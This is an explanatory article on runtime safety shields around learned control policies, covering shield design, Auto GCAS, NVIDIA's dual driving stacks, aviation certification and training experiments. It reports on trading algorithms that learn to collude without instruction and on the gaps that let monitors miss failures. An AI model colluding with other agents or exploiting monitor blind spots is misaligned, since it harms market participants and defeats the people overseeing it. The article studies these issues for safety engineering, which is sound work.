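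A shield should also be permissive, meaning it steps in only when it must. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a paper on shields for systems with timing constraints, defines a correct shield as one that permits only safe outputs, and an unrestrictive one as one that permits all of them. The braking rule meets both conditions in principle, but following it exactly can produce odd behaviour. After one second of full braking, the car is doing 10 m/s and is 11 metres from the obstacle. If the policy still commands a constant speed, the rule allows it for one step, because that leaves exactly the 10 metres the car needs to stop. The brakes would release for a tenth of a second and come on again, and the car would come to rest touching the obstacle. Designers therefore add a margin, and usually require a larger one before returning control to the policy.

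### Four ways to build a shield

One short formula describes the car's safe set. Engineers rarely have such a formula for an aircraft in wind or a robot among people, so they need other ways to decide which actions are safe.

**Synthesis from temporal logic.** *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) starts from a safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". The rule can cover a sequence of events, for example that a valve must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. A program combines the rule with a simplified model of the surroundings that has a finite number of states, then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst possible move.

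*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to solve the game backwards. The program first marks the forbidden states as dangerous. It then marks every state from which the surroundings can force the system into a dangerous state, whatever the policy does. It repeats this step until it finds no more states to mark, and the unmarked states form the safe set. The calculation resembles the one behind ACAS X, except that it uses the worst case instead of an average penalty.

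The simplified model must include everything the real surroundings might do, but engineers can leave out details that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. Current methods can handle billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that real applications may need far more.

Assuming the worst can also leave no safe actions, for example if other drones may fly anywhere at any time. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the policy could still keep the risk of failure within a limit over some number of steps. But small risks can add up. In an example by Könighofer and colleagues, a risky action has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and the limit is 10% over four steps. The shield allows the action every time, because the policy could always choose safe actions afterwards. A policy that chooses the risky action at all four steps has a 34% chance of failing (1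 − 0.9⁴).

**Control barrier functions.** A barrier function is a formula whose value is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the car, it can be the spare distance, *h* = distance − *v*²/10. The shield limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*.

As *h* gets smaller, it has to fall more slowly, so it can approach zero without crossing it. With *k* = 2 per second, the car must brake at no less than 5 × (1 − 2*h*/*v*) m/s². If it is still doing 15 m/s, the minimum is zero at 30 metres, 3.3 m/s² at 25 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 22.5 metres. The shield starts braking earlier than the simple rule would, but more smoothly.

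Engineers using this method must have accurate equations of motion, find a suitable function, and prove that the brakes or controls are always strong enough to satisfy the condition. The condition applies at every instant, so a system that checks only ten times a second needs an extra margin.

A **predictive filter** simulates the proposed action followed by a recovery plan. If a car 25 metres away holds its speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes fully, it stops one metre short in the simulation, so the filter allows the action. From 23.5 metres, the car would need half a metre more than it has, so the filter rejects the action and uses the recovery plan from the previous check. Engineers don't need to calculate the whole safe set beforehand, but they need a recovery plan that ends in a state where the system can stay safely, and a computer fast enough to finish the simulation before the next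 action is due. A car can usually stay safely stopped, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its plan has to end in something like a steady climb or a holding pattern.

**Reachability analysis** calculates every state the system might reach when conditions vary within stated limits, rather than simulating one future. If the road might allow anything between 4 and 6 m/s² of braking, the shield has to use 4, and the stopping distance from 15 m/s rises to 28.1 metres. The result holds only while conditions stay within those limits. The computation needed to find the full safe set on a grid also grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 values for each variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Engineers can approximate the sets with simpler shapes, but the approximations must be conservative, so the shield then rejects some safe actions.

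### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

At 23.5 metres, holding speed is unsafe, and the shield can prevent it in three ways. It can replace the policy's proposal to hold speed with the fallback's action, full braking at 5 m/s². It can project the proposal onto the nearest safe action, braking at about 1.65 m/s². Or it can mask the unsafe options before the policy chooses. If the options are to hold speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s², the shield removes the first and the policy picks from the other two.

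Replacement is the easiest method to add to a finished policy. Projection changes the policy's action as little as possible, but it works only if actions lie on a scale. When an obstacle is straight ahead, for example, no sensible action lies midway between "turn left" and "turn right". The smallest change at one step can also force a larger one at the next. After braking at 1.65 m/s² for a tenth of a second, the car has no spare distance left and has to brake at the full 5 m/s². A barrier function avoids this jump by starting to brake earlier.

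Masking requires a policy that can take a list of forbidden actions as input. Several standard training algorithms have versions that can do this, according to Könighofer and colleagues. If the shield instead replaces actions during training, they advise assigning the reward to the action carried out, since the policy could otherwise learn that the rejected action caused the result. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), policies trained with a masking shield outperformed policies that got a shield only after training.

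### A shield around a fighter pilot

In May 2016, a student pilot in Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft then rolled upright and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) had taken over. ASTM cites this type of system as an example of a shield, with the pilot as the function that lacks assurance. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, climbs at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. It is closest to a predictive filter, because it checks whether one standard recovery would still clear the ground.

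Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose. Fighter pilots deliberately fly low and dive towards the ground, so a system that kept taking over would ruin their missions. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. They interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

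To find out what pilots would tolerate, engineers asked them to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots also rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Auto GCAS has to act within the "nuisance budget", the time between the point where a recovery stops being a nuisance and the last point where it would still clear the ground. A test pilot at Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, put the last moment at which an alert pilot could still prevent a crash at 1.5 seconds (Aviation Today, 2018). If the pilot has not reacted by then, the system can treat the situation as an emergency.

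Because Auto GCAS waits so long to intervene, it would not prevent every accident. Its design target was to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened before. By contrast, a shield built from a safe set puts safety first and interferes as little as it can within that limit.

The US Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were independent and represented real emergencies, the 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below about 0.2% per pull-up. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of the company's Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in December 2026, when she announced that Israel would fit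 the system to its own F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the US Navy also plans to install it on two types of aircraft.

These saves are good evidence that a shield can work in service around a policy that nobody can verify. They don't give a success rate because they leave out the crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively. A learned policy could similarly learn to take more risks if it trained with a shield that always rescued it without a penalty.

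### What the proof covers

The proof for a shield such as the braking rule has the form of a conditional statement. The system will never enter a state on the list of forbidden states, provided that:

- it starts in the safe set
- it moves as the model predicts, or within the limits the model allows
- the sensors report its state correctly, or within a stated error
- the shield and the fallback work, and act in time.

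The policy doesn't appear in these conditions, so the proof still holds if the developer retrains or replaces the network. But each condition is a claim about the real world that somebody has to support with other evidence.

Suppose a wet road reduces the car's braking from 5 to 4 m/s². The shield still waits until the car is 23.5 metres from the obstacle before braking, so the car hits it at about 6 m/s (22 km/h). Hobbs and colleagues point out that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the model. Allowing for worse roads in the model would prevent this crash, but would also make the shield brake earlier on dry roads.

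If the distance sensor reads two metres too long, the shield will let the car hold its speed when the obstacle is actually 22 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time. If a camera misses the obstacle, the shield won't brake at all. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision" but can't ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. So a shield that is supposed to be simple and trusted may still contain a learned component.

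A pedestrian who steps out ten metres ahead can immediately put the car outside the safe set. The proof then no longer applies, and the fallback can only reduce the speed of the impact. Preventing this would require a model that includes hidden pedestrians, as the one used by Schratter and colleagues did, and a car that slows down near anything that could hide one.

The list of forbidden states can also be incomplete. The braking shield forbids only a collision with the obstacle ahead. If a lorry is following closely, full braking may cause a rear-end collision, even though the shield works as its designers proved it would.

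## Does a shield make the whole system auditable?

The proof behind a shield doesn't depend on the policy, so an auditor can in principle skip the policy. For the braking car, the auditor would check one formula with two inputs, the program that applies it, the sensors and the brakes, and could ignore the 23,000 numbers in a network like Chae and colleagues'. If those parts are sound, the car won't hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors report in time, however badly the network was trained. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft ASTM's practice for shields, present it as a way to use functions that "would otherwise never be accepted" because certifying them is too hard or too expensive.

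The argument that a shield makes the whole system auditable holds only if the shield is independent of the policy. In Toyota's throttle software, one corrupted bit could disable both the throttle control and many of the checks on it. A shield that shares memory or a processor with a neural network could fail in the same way. While drafting the second edition, the ASTM group was still debating whether to pass the policy's output through the input manager before the monitor read it, to keep corrupted data from disturbing the monitor.

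Even with full independence, the auditor learns only the worst that the system can do on a list of harms.

### The five questions again

An auditor can read the shield's logic but not the policy's, and the shield's logic explains the system's behaviour only when the shield acts. In the braking example, the network alone determines how the car drives until it is about 23.5 metres from the obstacle.

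The shield improves traceability for the same small part of the behaviour. Auditors can now trace the requirement not to hit anything to a formula, a program and tests. They can still trace requirements about comfort, traffic law or making progress only to the reward and the training data, unless engineers also write those requirements into the shield.

Coverage improves the most. Engineers can prove that a shield with only a few inputs is correct over the whole range of those inputs, and under ASTM's practice any gap becomes an operating limit. But the auditor still needs to know how often the policy relies on the shield. Suppose a shield fails once in every 10,000 times it has to act. It would fail about once in 10,000 years with a policy that needs it once a year, but about every 100 days with one that needs it 100 times a day. Engineers can use logs to measure how often the policy needs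 the shield, without understanding the network.

A shield makes changes to the policy much easier to control. Nagarajan and colleagues say that ASTM wanted developers to be able to upgrade the policy after certification with as little recertification as possible. The proof still holds after the policy is retrained, but the shield may override the new policy more often. The developer therefore has to measure the override rate again, along with everything the shield doesn't cover.

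A shield also helps investigators if the system logs each proposed action and the shield's response. If the car hits an obstacle after the shield approved every action, one of the proof's conditions must have been false, and investigators can focus on finding out which. They won't be able to tell from the log why the network drove the car towards the obstacle.

### A learned driver beside a rule-based one

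Some production cars use a similar arrangement. In January 2026 NVIDIA described the driver-assistance system of the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, in which an end-to-end network does the core driving and a conventional "safety stack" runs in parallel. The driver must supervise and remains responsible. In TechYes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview*, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the second stack matters because, however well the network can reason, "we don't know what it can't do".

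How the car chooses between the two is less clear. In TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), Huang describes a "policy and safety evaluator" that falls back to the simpler stack when confidence is low. Ali Kani, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, gave the technology writer Ksenia Se a different example when she rode in the car with him. If the network finds a gap and proposes turning right at a red light where a sign forbids it, the conventional stack blocks the turn.

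The car may well use both the veto and the confidence-based switch, but an auditor would have to check them differently. The veto applies a traffic rule that anyone can read and test. The switch is only as reliable as the confidence estimate, and a network can be confident but wrong in unfamiliar conditions. None of these descriptions gives the threshold for switching, the rule for settling a disagreement, or how often the conventional stack takes over. In an interview with S&P Global, NVIDIA also mentioned tens of thousands of monitors that detect errors and corrupted data, but an auditor would want to know which errors they miss.

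The veto also depends on the car detecting the sign. Self Driving Cars 360 includes "world model perception" among NVIDIA's rule-based guardrails, and according to Se, NVIDIA's wider safety system combines conventional and AI-based models. The shield may therefore apply the right rule to a scene that the car has perceived incorrectly. NVIDIA calls the perception and planning in its conventional stack "safety-certified", which is reassuring about software faults. But if the certificate covers only malfunctions, it would not rule out a working detector failing to recognise a sign.

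Suppose the sign detector misses one sign in 1,000, and the network proposes a forbidden turn at one in 100 of the junctions with such signs. If the two mistakes are independent, the car makes a forbidden turn at one junction in 100,000. If glare that hides the sign from the detector also misleads the network, the figure could be as high as one in 1,000. The CLA relies mainly on cameras, with some radar and ultrasonic sensors, and both stacks presumably use the same sensors. An auditor therefore needs evidence about how often the detector and the network fail together before concluding that the second stack makes forbidden turns a thousand times rarer. Getting that evidence requires learning something about the network.

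An attentive driver may notice a sign that both stacks miss. But in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes the same pair of stacks in a car intended for future robotaxi services, which would have no driver. Se asks how much of the final safety case can rest on learned components, and NVIDIA has not yet answered publicly.

### Harms with no forbidden state

A shield needs a list of things that must never happen, and some failures can't be described that way. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that should eventually reach its destination. A monitor can never conclude that the drone has failed, because it might still arrive. A shield can block actions that make arrival impossible, such as draining the battery. Otherwise it has to guess when to step in, and it may interrupt a policy that would have succeeded by itself. Similarly, a car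 that always gives way never breaks a rule about collisions, but it can hold up traffic and confuse other drivers. Se found the CLA a little too polite.

Collusion between trading algorithms is harder still, because no single order is harmful. Suppose two traders know that a share priced at €50 is worth €51. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raises the price they both pay by 10 cents.

| Shares each trader buys | Price both pay | Profit for each |
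|---|---|---|
| 3,333 (competing) | €50.67 | €1,111 |
| 2,500 (colluding) | €50.50 | €1,250 |

Both earn more if both hold back. But if one buys 2,500 shares, the other can make about €1,406 by buying 3,750, so holding back isn't stable unless something discourages cheating.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a richer version of this market with traders that learned by trial and error. The algorithms could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, but they learned to earn more than competing traders would. When there was little random trading, they learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that somebody had traded too aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively themselves for a while, which made aggressive trading unprofitable for whoever started it. When there was a lot of random trading, aggressive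 orders sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the algorithms gave up on them too readily. Because they all became too cautious in the same way, they held back without any threat of punishment. In both cases, prices reflected the traders' information less well.

Hard blocks on price and size would not stop the collusion in the example above, because the colluding orders are smaller than the competing ones and so further from any limit. A rule against collusion would have to compare several firms' orders over time with what those firms would have done if they had competed, and a shield inside one firm has access to neither. An exchange or a regulator can see every firm's orders, but it would still have to estimate what the firms would have done under competition.

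These simulations show that a market can work badly as a whole even when every algorithm in it stays within its limits. They use simple learning algorithms and many repeated rounds, so they don't establish that algorithms in real markets collude.

### When the shield is learned too

Calculating a safe set on a grid becomes impractical with more than a few variables, so engineers may train a network to approximate it. The auditor then has to check that network instead of the policy. This can be worthwhile, because the auditor has a precise question to answer and the network may be small. But the winner of the 2026 competition for proof tools refuted half of the safety certificates it checked, and a shield built on a refuted certificate could have approved actions that lead to failure.

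The learned part of a shield can also be less obvious. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2023) describes an architecture, based on ASTM's, for a drone that taxis down the middle of a runway. A network estimates the drone's position from a camera on the right wing, and a simple controller steers. He and Schumann had two such networks and wanted the monitor to select whichever suited the conditions.

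To find out which network worked where, they simulated taxi runs of about three minutes each. Trying every combination of just five conditions with ten values each would take about 208 days on one simulator, so they fitted a statistical model to a smaller number of runs and repeatedly used it to choose the most informative run to do next. In one experiment, they put a piece of dirt on the camera lens. The first network was better overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor would switch to it if it detected dirt in one of those places.

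The resulting rules are readable. One example allows a switch after 11 a.m. if the image has been too blurred for ten seconds and the other network has not been active in the last 20 seconds. But to find out why the limit is 11 a.m., an auditor has to examine the statistical model and the simulator behind it. The monitor can also hand control to a second network that nobody has verified, because the model predicts it will perform safely in those conditions. It uses a conventional fallback only if neither network is good enough. The evidence for the switch between networks is therefore statistical, even though the program that carries it out could be certified in the ordinary way.

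### What credit do regulators give?

A regulator can ask for less evidence about a policy if a shield surrounds it. ASTM wrote its practice to allow this, and applies the function's assurance level only to the shield's parts. One of the drafters, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed the example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with a shield as the first backup and the pilot as the second. But the FAA's roadmap excludes systems that learn in flight from its first approvals.

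The usual guide to developing aircraft systems, SAE International's ARP4754B, is stricter. If a catastrophe would require two independent parts to both fail, engineers can develop one at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B. In principle, a learned controller behind an independent level A shield could therefore be developed at level C, but no lower.

It isn't clear that regulators would accept even this for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither EASA nor the FAA has reduced the evidence required just because a network was part of a larger system, but that doesn't settle how they would treat a network with an independent shield. In the FAA's example, Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network, the pilot's role counted only in the hazard assessment that put the whole function at level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA is considering in-flight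 monitors as one way to meet its objectives for AI. It expects additional safety measures where nobody can fully explain a network's logic.

Credit is easier to get when the shield can remove most of the danger by itself. European rules for medium-risk drone flights require more evidence for riskier operations. The German Aerospace Center studied a cargo drone that would fly low over unpopulated land, with a shield that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that such monitoring can reduce the assessed risk. The medical software standard gives similar credit for outside protection, and the US market access rule goes further by requiring no examination of the algorithm.

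As of December 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have published a general rule on how much a shield reduces the evidence needed for a learned function. The planned joint standard won't provide one for levels A and B, but the FAA has paid for research into what a level A argument might look like.

### A level A argument for the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) studies a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline after touchdown. The team, mostly from GE Aerospace, assumed that a failure could be catastrophic, so the system would need level A. The FAA published the study in July 2026, but it isn't FAA policy.

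Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three separate units. Each unit has a filter that rejects unfamiliar images and a network that calculates the aircraft's distance from and angle to the centreline. A conventional flight management computer combines the three results and sends commands to the autopilot. The team proposes using its new argument only for the units with networks, while existing standards such as DO-178C can still cover the rest.

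The argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative for software that existing standards don't fit. A product must have three of them:

- Intent: the written requirements correctly and completely capture what people want from the product.
- Correctness: the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions.
- Innocuity: anything in the product that the requirements didn't call for has no unacceptable effect.

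Innocuity is the hardest property to show for a network, because nobody can point to the parts that the requirements didn't call for. Paul and colleagues therefore have engineers list every way the unit could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, including ordinary mistakes by a well-trained network. The engineers then show that a requirement deals with each one, either in the unit or in the equipment that receives its output. If requirements deal with every item on the list, nothing in the network can cause unacceptable harm, whatever its weights are.

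This reasoning is valid only if the list is complete. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is hard to prove for real-world systems, and they don't claim it for their own list. Their list includes two failures of the network itself: wrong answers on slightly distorted images, and unfamiliar images that the filter rejects.

The architecture also has to catch a third kind of mistake, a wrong answer to an image that looks normal. The unit can't detect this alone because it has no information beyond its training. The flight management computer therefore compares the three results and must announce a failure if all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. As written, the rule would not raise an alarm if two units agreed on the same wrong position, which could easily happen if their networks learned from similar data.

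The study also examines a system that has no safe way to stop working. A shield could reject every doubtful image, but the team rates losing all three results as catastrophic, just like a misleading result. An aircraft moving fast along a runway still needs steering. If a pilot is on board, the alarm can prompt them to take over. Paul and colleagues also consider a version with no human involved, but they don't specify another controller that could take over after the alarm.

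The ten-cycle delay before the alarm could matter too, but the study doesn't give the length of a cycle. An aircraft rolling at 30 m/s and pointing 5 degrees off the centreline drifts sideways at about 2.6 metres per second. It would drift 2.6 metres before the alarm at ten cycles a second, and 26 metres at one cycle a second, the rate at which the training images were taken. A drift of 26 metres is enough to leave a runway 45 metres wide.

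The evidence behind the example also falls far short of what level A would require. The team used a network with about 2,300 adjustable numbers that other researchers had trained on 179,327 simulated images of one runway. The images all came from a camera on the right wing, and those researchers had shrunk them to 8 by 16 pixels to make the network easier to verify. The network's squared error was four to six times as large on night images as on daylight ones. Paul and colleagues use the network to develop their argument and don't claim that it is fit for use in an aircraft.

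Many steps in the argument still need evidence. The team asks how to define an unfamiliar image precisely enough to build the filter, how to test whether a data set represents all the conditions an aircraft will meet, and how to detect a network's failures in flight. They also don't know how to assign a network a failure probability like that of an ordinary sensor, so engineers can't calculate whether three units are enough.

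## How much performance does a shield cost?

Even if an auditor can check a shield completely, few people will want a car that crawls because of it. To work out the cost of a shield, it helps to compare four policies on the same measure of success. Here is an example with invented figures for a delivery robot:

| Policy | Parcels per hour |
|---|---|
| Best policy with no safety rule | 30 |
| Best policy that never hits anyone | 27 |
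| Best policy that the shield permits | 22 |
| Policy that training produced | 20 |

The total loss of 10 parcels is the sum of three differences:

(unrestricted − safe) + (safe − shielded) + (shielded − achieved) = 3 + 5 + 2.

The safety rule lowers performance by 3 parcels for any robot that obeys it, with or without a shield. Over-strictness lowers it by another 5 parcels, because the shield also blocks some safe actions. The learning loss is 2 parcels, because training did not find the best policy that the shield permits. Engineers can reduce these losses by changing the rule, the shield or the training, respectively.

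Experimenters rarely know the best value a policy could reach with or without a shield, so they usually train one policy of each kind and compare the results. But the unshielded policy also loses some performance to imperfect learning. If that loss is large enough, the shielded policy does better, even though a shield can't raise the best value a policy could reach.

### The price of the rule

*Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, 2024) illustrates this loss of performance with a car that has to cross the path of a moving obstacle. If the car only loses points for a collision, it may clip the obstacle, but if it must never collide, it slows down to let the obstacle pass and arrives later.

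How much a shield reduces performance depends on exactly what the rule forbids. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which an agent may incur an average cost of up to 0.5. The best policy takes a risky action half the time, for an average reward of 0.5 and an average cost of exactly 0.5. A shield that always blocks the risky action rules this policy out. A limit on average cost makes sense for tyre wear, but hardly for collisions with pedestrians.

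Engineers can also reduce the performance loss by narrowing the rule. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) explain in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that they often settle for "legal safety", under which a car isn't at fault for collisions that other road users make unavoidable. No car could satisfy a rule against every collision, since somebody can drive into it even when it's parked.

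### Training inside a perfect shield

Several researchers had reported that shields hold back learning. A policy that doesn't take its shield into account may also keep proposing unsafe actions, so that control switches rapidly between the policy and the fallback. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proved that neither problem has to limit final performance. If a policy trains inside a perfect shield and keeps the same shield afterwards, it can come as close as desired to the best safe policy. Such a shield is not too strict, and any performance lost in learning shrinks towards zero as training continues.

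A perfect shield passes on every action that is certain to keep the system in the safe set, and replaces every other action with one that does. The theorem also assumes that:

- every training run starts in the safe set
- the laws of motion, the rewards and the shield don't change over time
- rewards have an upper and lower limit, and later rewards count for less than earlier ones
- the learning algorithm would find the best policy for an ordinary problem without a shield.

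The proof treats the shield as part of the learner's environment. In the earlier example, a car is 23.5 metres from an obstacle, travelling at 15 m/s, and can hold its speed, brake at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². Holding speed is unsafe, so the shield replaces it with braking at 5 m/s². The learner still has three choices, but two of them have the same effect, so the best choice is exactly as good as the better of the two safe actions.

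The same holds in every state. Write φ(*s*, *a*) for the action that the shield passes on when the policy proposes *a* in state *s*. The value *V* of the best policy inside the shield satisfies

*V*(*s*) = max over all *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ × average *V*(next state)],

where *r* is the immediate reward and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of the future. The best safe policy satisfies

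*V*(*s*) = max over safe *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*) + γ × average *V*(next state)].

As *a* ranges over all the actions, φ(*s*, *a*) covers exactly the safe ones, so the two equations are the same. The 2025 version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which contains the full proof, adds that the equation has only one solution because γ is below 1, so the two best values must be equal. The paper also shows that a policy within some margin of the best value inside the shield is within the same margin of the best safe policy's value.

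For the same reason, more training can't make up for an over-strict shield. If a shield permits only some of the safe actions, the policy can at best learn to choose well among those. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes, and it doesn't apply to a policy that gets its shield only after training.

### Tests with a simulated car

Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated safety problems. In the Goal task, a small robot car has to reach a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it has to follow a circle as fast as possible without crossing a square wall. They trained each method from five random starting points, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

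Both shields use the same learned fallback controller. The value-based shield uses a neural network's estimate of whether an action is safe. The rollout-based shield is a predictive filter that permits an action if the fallback could then bring the car nearly to a stop within 100 steps without a collision. For comparison, one policy was trained without a shield, and each run ended at the first violation. Another was trained with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that limits the average number of violations but doesn't block any actions.

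| Method | Violations during training | Final score on Goal | Final score on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout-based shield | None | Level with the others | Highest |
| Value-based shield | Some, but fewer than without a shield | Level with the others | Level with no shield |
| No shield | Many | Level with the others | Below the rollout-based shield |
| CPO | Many | Level only after much longer training | Level with no shield, after much longer training |

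The rollout-based shield can't have raised the best possible score on Circle, so it must have reduced the learning loss. Oh and colleagues suggest that a car learning to go fast near a wall wastes much of its training on crashes. On Goal, the direct route often misses the obstacles anyway, so a shield has fewer crashes to prevent.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem, because nobody knows how close either shield was to perfect. The task also favored shielding, since the car, unlike an aircraft, could always stop safely. The team chose the value-based shield's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best scores and fewest violations.

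Perfect shields are hard to obtain. According to Oh and colleagues, the standard exact calculation doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at four. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane already has six: two positions, two speeds, its tilt and how fast the tilt is changing. The simulated car receives 40 sensor values in one task and 72 in the other, so Oh and colleagues had to approximate the safe set with neural networks. An auditor would then have to examine those networks.

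### A cautious following distance

A shield that engineers can't calculate exactly has to err on the side of caution. The rule for following another car in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of driving formulas that Mobileye proposed, shows how expensive this can be. The rule asks what gap would prevent a collision if the car in front suddenly braked as hard as it could. If both cars are travelling at speed *v*, the gap is

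*vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)²/2*b* − *v*²/2*f*.

Here *t* is the rear car's response time, *a* is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b* is its minimum deceleration once it starts braking, and *f* is the front car's maximum deceleration. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's braking distance.

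Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car might brake at 8 m/s². The engineers have to decide how hard they can rely on the rear car to brake.

| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before responding | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
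| Rear car's braking distance, from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 36.75 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Required gap | 40.4 m | 22.0 m |
| Cars per hour in one lane | about 1,590 | about 2,670 |

The last row assumes that every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the required gap. At 20 m/s, 72 kilometres of traffic pass a given point in an hour. Each car and its gap take up 45.4 metres under the more cautious assumption and 27 metres under the other, so the more cautious assumption reduces the capacity of the lane by about 40%. Training cannot recover this capacity, because the shield forbids the shorter gap.

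Whether this is too strict depends on the brakes and the road. If the cars can always brake at 6 m/s², the extra 18.4 metres are unnecessary. If the road may be wet and the car can't detect this, a safe car needs the longer gap, even though it reduces the road's capacity. A sensor that reliably measured the road's grip would let the shield use the shorter gap on dry days, which would improve performance without weakening the safety rule. Better evidence about the brakes could do the same.

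### When shields interfere with learning

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking in two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They trained each of five standard learning algorithms from ten random starting points. All the shields used the same safe set, and none of the shielded policies left it.

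The table shows the drone results for four of the algorithms, where a score closer to zero is better. Here, replacement means choosing a safe action at random, and both shielded versions trained with a small penalty for each proposal the shield changed.

| Learning algorithm | Score without shield | Violation rate without shield | Score with replacement | Score with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
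| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.28 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 | −0.24 |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

In three of the four rows, the unshielded policies had barely learned the task, so the shields' large apparent gains are less informative than the results for PPO with discrete actions, which flew well and safely without a shield. Replacement matched that policy's score, but projection and masking did worse, with masking at −0.25. Since the safe set was the same, the difference is probably due to poorer learning. Some of it may be chance, because the shielded scores had standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.14.

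Part of the gap may arise because a small correction by the projecting shield at one step can force a larger one at the next, as happened with the braking car. With SAC, the projecting shield changed about half of all actions after training, while the replacing shield changed about 5%.

Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out, not the one the policy proposed. In the experiments, this made no difference to the score with SAC and replacement. With discrete PPO, it lowered the score from −0.11 to −0.42, and the shield ended up overriding 82% of the policy's actions. PPO is designed for training data that come from its current policy, a condition that no longer holds when the shield chooses the actions.

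### Agents that come to rely on the shield

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, found the same problem with PPO. In a spacecraft docking task, PPO never docked successfully when it learned from the shield's actions.

Their study covered 88 combinations of task, algorithm, shield and training method, with ten agents for each. In the docking tasks, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at less than 0.2 m/s. A speed limit that falls with distance keeps it from approaching too fast. After training, they tested each agent 100 times with the shield on and 100 times with it off. These are the results for PPO when the spacecraft moves in two dimensions:

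| Shield during training | Penalty | Success with shield on | Success with shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates the fallback | None | 92% | 34% |
| Simulates the fallback | For needing the shield | 73% | 46% |
| Checks a formula for the safe set | None | 85% | 83% |
| Checks a formula for the safe set | For needing the shield | 88% | 89% |
| None | For breaking the speed limits | 67% | 68% |

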